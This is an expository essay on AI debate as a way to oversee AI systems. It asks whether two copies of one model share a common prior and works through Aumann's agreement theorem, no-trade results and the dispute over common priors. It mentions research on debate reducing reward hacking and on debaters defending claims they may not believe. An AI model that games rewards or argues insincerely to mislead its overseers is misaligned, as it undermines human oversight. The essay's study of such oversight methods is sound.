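# Whether self-play debaters share a common prior, and what Aumann's agreement theorem implies for AI debate

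## Two copies of one model argue before a judge

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers are too hard for their overseers to check directly. Two AI systems argue about a question in front of a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge decides which made the better case. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way to train systems that outperform the people overseeing them. The two debaters are often copies of one model. A known result in probability theory is that, under certain conditions, rational agents who start from the same beliefs cannot knowingly end up with different ones. If two copies of a model start from the same beliefs, it is not obvious why they disagree, or what a judge can learn from their debate.

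Suppose a city plans a driverless metro line and wants to know whether the line will overrun its budget by more than half. One copy of the model argues that it will, and the other argues that it won't. Both have the same ground surveys, contracts and cost estimates, and they agree on every figure, but they disagree about which past projects to compare the line with. The debater who predicts a modest overrun compares it with other railways. Its opponent replies that the tunnels are routine and the control software is the hard part, so the line should be compared with large computing projects. The choice matters a good deal because average cost overruns are 40% for rail and 73% for information technology, according to figures cited in *Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues of how planners forecast from past projects.

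Many disputes get easier to judge as the debaters narrow them down. Irving and his co-authors imagine two debaters recommending holidays in Alaska and Bali. One objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, the other answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks, and the judge can look that up. The metro dispute also narrows, but to whether a driverless metro is more like a railway or a software project, and none of the documents answers that.

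### How a debate runs

In a debate, each debater defends one side of a question. In many experiments, the prompt (the experimenters' written instructions to the model) assigns that side. The debaters take turns making short statements, and the judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict. The winner gets a reward, and the loser loses the same amount. During training, the reward is a number used to adjust the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine how it responds) so that winning behaviour becomes more likely.

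*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example of self-play, in which a model trains against itself or a copy of itself. At Google DeepMind, the researchers trained one model as both a solver, which answers a mathematics problem, and a critic, which responds to the solution. Training in both roles updated the same weights. A weaker model, which they left unchanged, voted eight times on each exchange. If six of the eight votes went to the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

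Copies here are instances of a model with identical weights, but they can behave differently. In the DeepMind set-up, each role had its own prompt and its own reasoning, which was hidden from the opponent and the judge. A language model also usually picks its words by random sampling, so one copy can give different answers to the same prompt.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 without training them to debate. One copy defended a true statement and the other a false one, each in three turns of at most 100 words. The experimenters required each debater to keep its reasoning consistent with its side throughout, because developers tune such models to be truthful. Without the rule, the two copies might have drifted towards the same position and merely worded it differently.

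The opposition between debaters can have more than one source. In that experiment, it came from the prompt and the rules. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one, but they still compete to win. Under one of the DeepMind prompts, the critic was supposed to confirm correct solutions and attack only material flaws, but it still received more reward whenever the judge voted against the solver.

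### Priors, evidence and odds

A prior is the set of probabilities an agent assigns before taking the evidence in question into account. A posterior is what the agent assigns afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. If the probability of a claim is *p*, its odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), so a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

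posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability of the claim unchanged.

MIT OpenCourseWare's course notes *Bayesian Updating* (2022) apply the rule to a screening test for a disease that half a percent of people have. The test is positive for 99% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it. The prior odds are 0.005 / 0.995, about 1 to 199, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99 / 0.02, or 49.5. Multiplying them gives posterior odds of about 1 to 4, so someone who tests positive has roughly a 20% chance of having the disease, even though the result raised the odds almost fiftyfold.

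If the person had instead come to a specialist clinic where one patient in ten has the disease, the prior odds would be 1 to 9. The same positive result would multiply them by 49.5, giving posterior odds of 5.5 to 1, or a probability of about 85%. Two doctors could agree on how accurate the test is and on what it showed, and still assign probabilities of 20% and 85%, because one counts the patient among the general public and the other among the clinic's patients.

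Like the doctors, the two copies arguing over the metro disagree about the reference class, the set of past cases whose frequency serves as the starting probability for a new one. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, explains that one can classify the same event in various ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that this is a problem for versions of the main theories of probability, including subjectivist ones, which treat a probability as a degree of belief, and not just for the frequency theories that philosophers usually associate it with. If he is right, the debaters can't avoid the problem by treating their probabilities as degrees of belief.

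Planners constantly have to choose a reference class. Cantarelli and colleagues cite average overruns ranging from 1% to 238% across 25 types of project, so how a project is classified can matter more than its details. There is also no neutral choice of how broad the class should be. A class of all construction projects is large but mixes very different things, while a narrow class fits better but may be too small to be reliable. One pair of researchers in the review built four reference classes for a single project, ranging from construction in general to the finishing works of offices. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, so its natural class is empty and forecasters have to use data from other novel and complex projects.

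Several of the forecasting methods in the review use a reference class as the prior, starting from the record of past projects and updating on evidence about the current one. For the metro, the starting odds come from the record of railways or of computing projects, and the likelihood ratios from the surveys and contracts. The copies can agree on every likelihood ratio and still reach different posteriors if they start from different reference classes.

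### Knowing, and knowing that others know

Everyone can know something without its being common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive in class knowing that the instructor will be late, though each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

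The extra levels change what people can work out. Another of the encyclopedia's examples, reduced here to two diners, shows how. Both have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person at the table has sauce on her face and that he will keep ringing a bell until everyone messy has wiped it off. Both diners already knew that somebody was messy, and at the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce, concluded that the cook meant her, and wiped her face. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Each learned that she was messy from the other's failure to move, and the cook's announcement made that possible.

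*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proves that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. Agents have a common prior when all their posteriors follow from one probability distribution, given what each has learned. The intuition, as the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson explain on Econlib, is that another person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything that person knows. An agent who learns that an equally rational colleague is more pessimistic has learned that the colleague probably knows something discouraging, and should become more pessimistic too.

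All of this concerns what agents believe, but debaters are told to argue. Suppose someone asks each copy in private, with no side to defend, how likely the metro is to overrun by more than half. The answer is the model's neutral estimate. If one copy answers 30% and the other 60%, their disagreement is genuine, because they hold different probabilities. If both answer 45% and then argue for opposite verdicts, their disagreement is strategic, meaning that what they say differs because of their incentives or assigned sides, whatever they believe. The transcripts might be identical in both cases.

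Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* that debate experiments have tended to overlook whether debaters believe what they argue. Experimenters usually call the debater with the wrong answer the liar, but defending a false answer is lying only if the debater believes it is false. A debater may sincerely defend the wrong answer, or argue for the right one without believing it.

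### An argument in five steps

With these terms in hand, the puzzle about copies becomes an argument whose steps one can check separately.

1. The two debaters are copies of one model, so they have the same weights.
2. Because they have the same weights, they share a prior.
3. Agents with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree.
4. So the opposition between the copies is strategic.
5. So when the dispute is about priors, only the judge's prior can settle it.

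Step 4 could be true even if step 2 is false, because a prompt that assigns sides will produce opposition whatever the copies believe. Step 5 could be false even if all the earlier steps are true.

Step 1 can be checked against the engineers' own descriptions of how they built the system. It holds for the DeepMind training and for the two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, but not for every AI debate, because some experimenters have models from different companies debate each other.

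Step 2 needs both conceptual work and measurement. Weights are numbers inside a program and a prior is a probability distribution over claims about the world, so somebody has to say how weights yield a prior. *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026), which breaks Aumann's result into simpler parts, offers a more modest condition than a common prior, namely that two agents hold the same probabilities if they happen to have the same information. This looks testable by giving two copies identical text and comparing their estimates. But debaters never have quite identical text, because one prompt reads "argue yes" and the other "argue no". The copies may still share a prior if a prompt is just one more thing each has learned. If the prompt changes the prior itself, then sharing weights tells us much less about whether the debaters have a common prior.

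Step 3 has been proved, but it is an open question whether debaters meet the proof's conditions. They would have to update by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of each other's probabilities. In a debate the copies exchange speeches, and a speech from a copy assigned to argue for an overrun is poor evidence of how likely that copy thinks an overrun is.

The useful evidence for step 4 is how a model answers when it has no side to defend. Carro and colleagues (2025) asked each model every question five times before any debate, then reworded the questions to check whether its stance held. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had copies of a model debate each other and bet privately, after every speech, on their own chances of winning. Those bets give some evidence of how the copies update, but they are about winning, and a debater could think an overrun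 unlikely and still expect to persuade the judge otherwise.

The inference in step 4 is also risky because it rules out one explanation of the opposition and adopts another by default. In a similar case, Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of cost estimates that found no evidence of honest over-optimism and attributed the errors to deliberate misrepresentation, without clear evidence of that either. Two copies might differ because of strategy, or because one of them sampled an unlucky train of thought and reasoned badly from it.

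Step 5 depends on the word "only" in it. Irving and colleagues already worried that a judge's existing beliefs could decide a debate when a debater's case relies on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Experiments can check how often this happens by recording what judges believe before and after a debate, since those beliefs would not change if priors alone decided verdicts. Carro and colleagues did this in 2026 with 507 human participants, about half of whom were meant to start from a mistaken general view of the topic.

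The choice between reference classes might depend on how well each has predicted in the past, as well as on the judge's prior. In one comparison that Cantarelli and colleagues review, forecasts from past projects beat the rival methods only when those projects were similar enough to the new one. A debater could cite results like that to argue for using railways or software as the reference class. The judge would still have to decide how far results from other projects apply to a driverless metro.

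## Aumann's theorem and the exchange of opinions, 1976 to 2005

Aumann's proof that agents with a common prior cannot knowingly disagree takes only a few lines of a four-page paper. He wrote that he was publishing it "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once one has the right framework. Most of the work is in building that framework, which has to describe what each agent knows and what each knows about the other's knowledge.

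### States and partitions

The model starts with a list of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is the true one. Each state describes everything relevant, including what each agent has learned. The prior assigns a probability to each state. An event is a set of states, so the event that the metro overruns by more than half is the set of states in which it does.

An agent's partition divides the states into cells that do not overlap, and she learns only which cell contains the true state. Her posterior for an event is the fraction of her cell's probability that lies inside the event.

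Suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Alice's partition has the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Bob's has {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. They want to know whether the true state is 3 or 4. The true state is 1.

Alice learns only that the state is 1, 2 or 3. One of those three is in the event, so her posterior is 1/3. Bob learns only that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two of those four are in the event, so his posterior is 1/2. They have the same prior and neither has made a mistake, so they disagree only because they have learned different things.

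Each can also work out the other's posterior, and they still disagree. In all three states that Alice considers possible, Bob's cell would be {1, 2, 3, 4}, so she knows that his posterior is 1/2. Bob can't rule out state 4, where Alice's cell would be {4, 5, 6}, but her posterior would still be 1/3, so he knows hers too.

This is compatible with the theorem because their opinions are not common knowledge. If the state were 4, Alice would think it might be 5 or 6, and in those states Bob's posterior would be 0. Since Bob can't rule out state 4, he doesn't know whether Alice knows his opinion. Aumann gives a similar four-state example, in which one agent's posterior is 1/2 and the other's is 1/3. Each knows the other's posterior, but one thinks the other may not know his.

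A mechanical test shows whether an event is common knowledge. It starts at the true state, moves to any state that Alice couldn't rule out there, then to any state that Bob couldn't rule out from the new one, and keeps alternating. The event is common knowledge if it contains every state reachable this way, whichever agent goes first. In the example, Alice's cells lead from 1 to 3, Bob's from 3 to 4, Alice's from 4 to 6, Bob's from 6 to 7 and Alice's from 7 to 9. All nine states are reachable, so before anyone speaks, Alice and Bob have common knowledge only of things that are true in all nine.

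### The proof and its premises

Let M be the set of all states reachable from the true one. If M contains one state from a cell of Alice's partition, it contains the whole cell, since she can't tell those states apart. The same holds for Bob, so M consists of complete cells of each partition. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's posterior for an event A is *a* and Bob's is *b*.

1. Alice's posterior is *a* in every state of M. So in each of her cells within M, a fraction *a* of the cell's probability lies inside A.
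2. Adding up those cells gives P(A and M) = *a* × P(M).
3. Bob's posterior is *b* in every state of M, so adding up his cells gives P(A and M) = *b* × P(M).
4. P(M) is not zero, so *a* = *b*.

Both numbers equal P(A | M), the probability of A for someone who knew only that the state was in M. By the same reasoning, if every class in a school is 40% girls, the whole school is 40% girls, so the head teacher can't sort the same pupils into sports teams that are all 60% girls.

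Leifer and Duarte (2022), in *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, write out the proof for any number of agents and show that it still works when the agents describe their uncertainty with quantum states instead of ordinary probabilities. On their account, the result depends on the structure of common knowledge and on the rule for conditioning on new information.

The proof relies on the common prior when it uses the same P in steps 2 and 3. If Alice and Bob had different priors, each would still have an average over M, but the two averages could differ. Researchers later disputed whether rational agents must share a prior.

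Step 1 assumes Bayesian updating when it treats each posterior as a fraction of a cell. Aumann recognized that two people may respect each other's judgement and still suspect each other of systematic biases when they update, such as disregarding unpleasant information.

The posteriors are constant across M because they are common knowledge. Aumann remarks that two people have this common knowledge if they tell each other their posteriors and trust each other, which debaters with assigned sides have little reason to do.

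Alice must also know what Bob would learn in each state, though not what he has actually learned. Aumann argues that this assumption does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state already includes how information reaches each person.

### Reaching agreement by taking turns

Agents whose opinions are not yet common knowledge can announce them. In Aumann's example, two people start out considering every possible bias of a coin equally likely. Each tosses the coin once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each works out what the other saw, and both change their probability to 1/2.

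The inference is harder if neither knows how many tosses the other had. Someone who has seen three heads and one tail would also announce 2/3, and so would someone who has seen a single head. The two may then still disagree after one exchange, so they announce their revised opinions and update again. Aumann said this would continue until they agreed.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that agents with a common prior and finite partitions reach agreement in this way. After each announcement, the listener discards every state in which the speaker would have announced a different number. The following example has nine states.

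Alice announces 1/3. She would have said 0 if her cell had been {7, 8, 9}, so it becomes common knowledge that the state is between 1 and 6. Bob had already ruled out those three states, so he learns nothing new about which state is true.

Bob announces 1/2. In state 5 or 6 he would have said 0, so it is now common knowledge that the state is between 1 and 4. Alice already knew the state was in that range.

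Alice announces 1/3 again. If the state had been 4, her cell would have been {4, 5, 6}, Bob's announcement would have eliminated 5 and 6, and she would have said 1. So Bob rules out state 4, which leaves him with {1, 2, 3}, and he announces 1/3.

In the transcript, Alice keeps her opinion and Bob comes to agree with her. He already knows her opinion before the conversation begins, and he changes his mind only when she repeats it. Like the diners with sauce on their faces, he learns from the other person's failure to react.

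The event {3, 4} is false in state 1, so Bob moved towards the truth. If the true state had been 3, the conversation would have gone the same way and he would have moved away from the truth. The procedure guarantees agreement, but in a given case the agreed opinion can be further from the truth than one of the opinions it replaced.

The process must end because each announcement either splits a cell of the listener's partition or leaves it unchanged, and a finite set of states allows only finitely many splits. Once no announcement by either agent would split a cell, each agent can predict the other's announcement in every remaining state. The posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

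Two people who already agree can both become more confident by exchanging opinions, so the process is not bargaining towards a midpoint. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong illustrates this with a coin that is equally likely to favour heads or tails and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. The coin is tossed twice, and two people each see one of the tosses, picked at random, without knowing which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads. When the first announces 90%, the second realises that the first also saw heads, possibly on the other toss, and goes up to about 94%. When she announces her new figure, the first goes up to about 94% too.

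### What an outsider can infer from the transcript

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that, for any number *n*, one can construct a case in which two agents with a common prior repeat the same conflicting opinions for *n* − 1 steps and then agree. A judge who sees two speakers keep contradicting each other therefore cannot conclude from that alone that they started from different priors or that one of them is being unreasonable.

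Forty years later, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved a much more general result in *Rational Dialogues*. They showed that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could be the start of a conversation between two perfectly rational agents with a common prior. The one restriction is that when a speaker announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once, since certainty amounts to claiming a proof.

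In one of their examples, the two speakers alternately announce 1/4, four times in all, and then both switch to 3/4. The second speaker's first 1/4 rules out some states in which that speaker would already have been certain. Each later 1/4 rules out another group of states, until only those where the probability is 3/4 remain. In another example, an expert says 3/4 throughout, while a pupil keeps answering 1/4 before switching to 3/4.

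So a judge who has only the announced probabilities can't rule out a common prior, however long the speakers have disagreed. But the proof shows only that a suitable prior and private information exist, not that they are likely. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis build the states to fit the transcript, working backwards from the final agreement. A judge who knows what each debater has read could reasonably find such an arrangement far-fetched.

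### Agreement that leaves information unused

Two agents can agree completely and still miss something they could easily have found out together. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one random bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and each estimates the probability that the bits differ. Whatever Alice sees, Bob's bit is equally likely to match it or not, so she says 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason.

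Neither learns anything from this, because both would have said 1/2 in every state. Their opinions are common knowledge and equal, as the theorem requires, and they will keep saying 1/2 forever. But if Alice told Bob her bit, he would know whether their bits differed.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare, and that with probability 1 a single step of the process takes the agents to the opinion they would have reached by sharing all their information. A small change to the example shows why. Suppose Bob's bit has a 51% chance of being 1. Alice then thinks the bits differ with probability 0.51 if she sees 0 and 0.49 if she sees 1, so Bob can work out her bit from her announcement.

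This solution depends on exact numbers. If Alice rounds her opinion to "about even", Bob is no better off than before. He must also know what probability she would give after each thing she might have seen, which is hard outside a toy example. The LessWrong reviewer concludes that people who imitate the process will often fail to agree unless they share their actual observations and analysis.

That is a point in favour of debate, where speakers can cite evidence and don't have to rely on numbers. In the metro case, however, both copies already have the surveys and contracts, so reading them out would give neither copy anything to update on.

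### Why a willing opponent is bad news

Two people who assign different probabilities to an event can always design a bet from which each expects to profit. Geanakoplos and Sebenius (*Don't Bet on It*, 1982) point out that an opponent's willingness to accept such a bet is evidence about the event. They show that if two people share a prior and know how each of them gets information, discussing whether a bet is acceptable reveals enough that they will no longer both accept it.

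*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) gives an example in which Alice and Bob consider an even-money bet of one dollar. A signal from 1 to 5 bears on who will win. Their common prior is as follows.

| Signal | Probability of this signal and Alice winning | Probability of this signal and Bob winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
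| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Neither Alice nor Bob sees the signal exactly. Alice can't tell 1 from 2 or 3 from 4, and Bob can't tell 2 from 3 or 4 from 5. The signal is 3.

Alice knows that it is 3 or 4. Those rows give a total of 0.20 for her winning and 0.10 for Bob winning, so she thinks she has a two-in-three chance. Bob knows that it is 2 or 3, and by the same calculation he thinks he has a two-in-three chance too. If they think no further, both accept.

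A more careful Alice asks whether Bob's acceptance should worry her. He would like the bet if the signal were 3. He would also like it if the signal were 4, because he would then put his chance of winning at five in nine. So she seems to learn nothing from his acceptance, and she still accepts. Bob reasons the same way.

The bet stops looking attractive once each considers when the other would accept. If the signal were 1, Bob would know it and refuse. So if Alice sees "1 or 2" and Bob is willing, the signal must be 2, which favours Bob by three to one, and Alice should refuse. Alice would also refuse at 5, so if Bob sees "4 or 5" and Alice is willing, the signal must be 4, and he should refuse. Alice, who has seen "3 or 4", can therefore work out that Bob will accept only if he has seen "2 or 3". The bet will go ahead only if the signal is 3, when the chances are even, so both will decline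 if they dislike risk even slightly.

Milgrom and Stokey's result covers trade of any kind. One economist called it the Groucho Marx theorem, after the comedian's remark about not joining any club that would have him as a member. It assumes that none of the traders likes risk, that they agree on how to interpret new information, and that before any private information arrives they have already made every exchange that would benefit some of them without harming others. If private information then arrives, and it is common knowledge that everyone is willing to make a further trade, everyone must be indifferent to that trade. If they all dislike risk, they don't trade at all.

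The proof is by contradiction. Suppose everyone accepts a further trade and at least one trader strictly prefers it, and let M be the event that this is common knowledge. The traders could have agreed beforehand to make that trade if M occurred and to do nothing otherwise. That plan would have been an improvement from the start, which contradicts the assumption that no improvements were left.

The traders in this theorem may have different priors over the facts that affect their payoffs, but they must agree on the likelihoods, meaning how probable each signal is given those facts. The two metro debaters are in this position if they agree on every likelihood ratio and differ only over the reference class. They could find a bet that both liked before either had opened a survey, and once they had made all such bets, the surveys would give them no further reason to bet.

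A similar argument applies to a debate. Let X be Alice's payoff in a zero-sum contest, for example 1 if the judge picks her and −1 if the judge picks Bob. Bob's payoff is −X. Suppose the two have a common prior, and it is common knowledge that each expects to come out ahead. Let M again be the set of reachable states. The average of X is above zero in each of Alice's cells within M, so it is above zero over the whole of M. But the average is below zero in each of Bob's cells within M, so it must also be below zero over the whole of M, which is a contradiction.

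So if two agents share a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge between them that each expects to win a zero-sum contest. This holds even if they don't know each other's exact probabilities.

Two people with a common prior can both be privately optimistic about their own chances. At signal 3, Alice and Bob each had good reason to put their own chance at two in three, and each knew that the other was optimistic. Prasad and Nguyen had copies of a model bet privately on their own success, so overconfidence on both sides would not by itself refute a common prior.

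The argument also doesn't rule out debate between rational agents with a common prior. A trader can turn down a bad bet, but a debater has to argue its assigned side even when it expects to lose.

### How long agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that the exchange of opinions ends but gave no useful limit on how long it takes. In *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005), Aaronson started from the conjecture that honest, rational people disagree in practice because reaching agreement might take an absurdly long conversation. He found that the conversation need not be that long.

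In Aaronson's approximate definition, two agents agree if their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their common prior. If they take turns announcing their current estimates, they agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages, however much either of them knows. They need at most 64 messages to come within 1/4 of each other with probability 3/4, and at most 8,000 to come within 0.05 with probability 95%.

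The proof tracks the average square of an agent's estimate across all states, weighted by the prior. An agent with no information has the same estimate in every state. Information spreads the estimates towards 0 and 1, which raises their average square. When Bob hears Alice's estimate and updates, the average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two. Until they agree in Aaronson's sense, this increase is more than δε² per message. Since the average square can't exceed 1, they must agree within 1/(δε²) messages.

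The messages can also be only two bits long. Aaronson imagines a bystander, Charlie, who has the same prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Each speaker says whether her estimate is well above, well below or close to Charlie's, rather than giving an exact number. The number of messages still grows only in proportion to 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant.

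This speed comes partly from how much rational agents with a common prior expect to influence each other. In Aaronson's example, Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice thinks there is a 90% chance. If they meet the theorem's assumptions, Alice should expect that hearing her number will move Bob to 90% on average, rather than only to 10% or 15%. He might end up a little above or below 90%, depending on what else he knows. People who argue rarely expect to influence each other this much.

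Aaronson's bound concerns only whether the agents agree with each other, and they may quickly agree on something false. He calculates the probability of agreement from their common prior, so if that prior fits the world badly, they may be in a state they thought very unlikely, where they still disagree.

Counting messages also leaves out the computation needed to compose them. If a state consists of 10,000 bits, there are 2 to the power of 10,000 possible states, and an exact Bayesian would have to average over an enormous number of them before saying anything. Agents with limited computing power could cheat by ignoring their evidence and always saying 1/2, in which case they would agree before exchanging a message.

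Aaronson therefore asks the agents to imitate ideal Bayesians so closely that a referee with unlimited computing power, who knew the true state and read the transcript, could hardly tell the difference. He assumes that each agent can calculate the quantity in dispute for any given state, and can draw random samples from her own posterior and from the posterior the other agent would have. The agents also add a little random noise to their messages to hide small errors in their estimates.

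Under these assumptions, the amount of computation doesn't depend on how much the agents know, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). For agreement within 1/4 with probability 3/4, that expression equals 262,144, and a number of steps exponential in 262,144 is far beyond any computer. Aaronson said the procedure was not practical, though he expected that others could improve it. His result shows that having a great deal of knowledge is no obstacle in principle, but it doesn't show that actual reasoners, human or artificial, can carry out the updating.

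Aaronson concluded that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement, and that we should look for the source of disagreement in differences between priors. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, argues that this conclusion is premature because Aumann's proof relies on assumptions that the theorem doesn't state. The agents must have common knowledge of which prior they share. It must also be common knowledge that they update on it by conditioning, that they update only on truths, and that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it.

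Lederman constructs examples in which two agents share a prior and update correctly on true information, but one of these conditions is not common knowledge. In each example, the agents' posteriors are common knowledge but still differ. The usual argument for a common prior is that rational people with the same evidence should have the same beliefs. Lederman observes that this gives us a reason to think they share a prior, but not that they know they do.

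If Alice suspects that Bob may have started from a different prior, she can attribute his low estimate to that instead of inferring that he has seen discouraging evidence. A debater that doesn't know its opponent is a copy of itself could do the same, even if they have the same prior.

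## The dispute over whether rational agents share a prior, from 1987

Aumann's theorem applies only to people who share a prior, so how widely it applies depends on whether rational people can have different priors. Economists' models had mostly assumed a common prior since the 1960s. From 1987 onwards, Aumann and his critics argued about what could justify the assumption.

### From a modelling choice to a claim about rationality

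John Harsanyi wanted to analyse games in which the players lack basic facts about each other. Two firms bidding for a metro contract, for instance, know their own costs but not their rival's. Each has a guess about the rival's costs, a guess about the rival's guess, and so on. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, mostly assumed that such beliefs are consistent, meaning that each player's beliefs come from conditioning the same probability distribution on what she knows. It is as if someone had drawn both firms' costs from an urn whose contents both firms knew, then shown each firm only its own.

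His theory also allowed inconsistent games, in which no such distribution exists. In Part III of the same work (1968), he showed that the basic distribution of a consistent game is essentially unique, and recommended treating games as consistent unless there was a special reason not to. This advice to modelers doesn't settle whether rational players have to be consistent.

In *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, Aumann (1987) defended the common prior assumption by arguing that people assign different probabilities because they have different information. He allowed "information" to include experience, upbringing and even genetic makeup. On this view, an engineer who distrusts software projects because her first one collapsed differs from her colleague in what she has seen, not in her prior.

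The broad reading makes the assumption hard to refute, since almost any difference between two people can count as information. But the reading is awkward when the difference is, say, a gene for pessimism, which is presumably as common in cities whose metro lines overrun as in cities whose lines don't. The gene's likelihood ratio is then 1, so a Bayesian who treated it as information would ignore it. If the gene makes her pessimistic, she isn't responding to it as evidence.

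### Morris and Gul object

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) asked why economists did not accept differences in personal probabilities as they accept differences in taste. Leonard Savage's standard theory of rational choice derives both probabilities and tastes separately for each person. Yet when one person prefers tea and another coffee, economists do not look for a difference in information to explain it.

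A frequent argument for assuming common priors is that if modellers could choose priors freely, they could produce almost any outcome they liked. Hellman reports and disputes this argument in *Almost Common Priors*. Even if it were right, it would only show that common priors are convenient.

In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), Gul asked what the prior in these models represents. On one reading, the model just records what people believe now, including what they believe about each other's beliefs. The prior stage is then meaningless, and so is an assumption about what everybody believed at that stage. On the other reading, the prior stage was a real time before the players learned anything that set them apart. Gul considered this reading distinctively non-Bayesian and found the common prior assumption problematic under it as well. Such a stage is also hard to reconcile with Aumann's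 broad sense of information, which includes genes and upbringing, because a person has both before she can form an opinion about metro lines.

Aumann's reply appeared directly after Gul's comment in *Econometrica*. According to Hanson's summary in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006), Aumann argued that if rationality is common knowledge, priors must be common, because rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs. Suppose two engineers have read the same files about the metro, and one says 30% and the other 60%. By Aumann's standard, at least one of them has made a mistake or knows something that isn't in the files. A critic can fairly ask which rule of rationality determines a single number from those files. Gul's question about meaning is separate from what rationality requires, and it has a better answer.

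### A test that needs only present beliefs

In this literature, a bet is any set of payoffs that add up to zero. The earlier no-bet results showed that people with a common prior can't have common knowledge that each of them expects to gain from a bet. Conversely, if they have no common prior and the number of states is finite, some bet exists for which it is always common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, proves this converse in under three pages and credits it to Morris and, independently, to Feinberg.

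An example with two states shows how the test works. The metro either overruns by more than half or it doesn't. Alice thinks such an overrun is 60% likely, Bob thinks it is 30% likely, and neither has any private information. Bob offers Alice a 45-cent ticket that pays one dollar if the overrun happens. The ticket is worth 60 cents to Alice and 30 cents to Bob, so each expects to gain 15 cents from the sale. Because neither has private information, these expected gains are common knowledge, so Alice and Bob have no common prior. If both had put the probability at 45%, any price that gave one an expected gain would have given the other an expected loss.

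Now suppose someone tells Alice how the project turned out, and Bob knows that she has found out but not what she heard. Alice's probability is now 100% in one state and 0% in the other, while Bob's is still 30% in both. A bet that Alice likes in both states would have to pay her in both, so Bob would be certain to lose and would refuse it. By the test, they now have a common prior, which is Bob's 30%. Alice reaches certainty by conditioning that prior on what she heard, and her old 60% no longer matters.

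Samet proves this geometrically. For each person, he takes the set of all priors consistent with the beliefs she would have in each state, which are the weighted averages of her posteriors. Before Alice hears the result, her set contains only 60% and Bob's contains only 30%. Afterwards, hers runs from 0% to 100% and includes Bob's figure. A common prior is a point in both sets. If the sets don't overlap, a dividing line fits between them, such as 45%, and gives the price of a bet that both people like. With more states, the line becomes a plane in a higher-dimensional space.

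This answers much of Gul's complaint about meaning. We can read "they have a common prior" as a statement about how people's present beliefs fit together, without claiming that there was an earlier stage when they all had the same information. Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, also set out to give the assumption a meaning where there was no earlier stage. But rational people need not pass the test, since Alice at 60% and Bob at 30% have broken no rule of probability.

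It also distinguishes having a common prior from having started with the same prior. In an example of Hellman's, there are eight states. One player initially gives states 1 to 6 a probability of 1/9 each and states 7 and 8 a probability of 1/6 each. The other gives states 1 to 4 a probability of 1/16 each and states 5 to 8 a probability of 3/16 each. The first player then learns whether the state is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8}, and the second learns whether it is in {1, 2, 3, 4} or {5, 6, 7, 8}. Each now considers the states she hasn't ruled out equally likely. Both could have reached these beliefs from a prior of 1/8 for every state, so Aumann's theorem applies to them, although they began with different priors.

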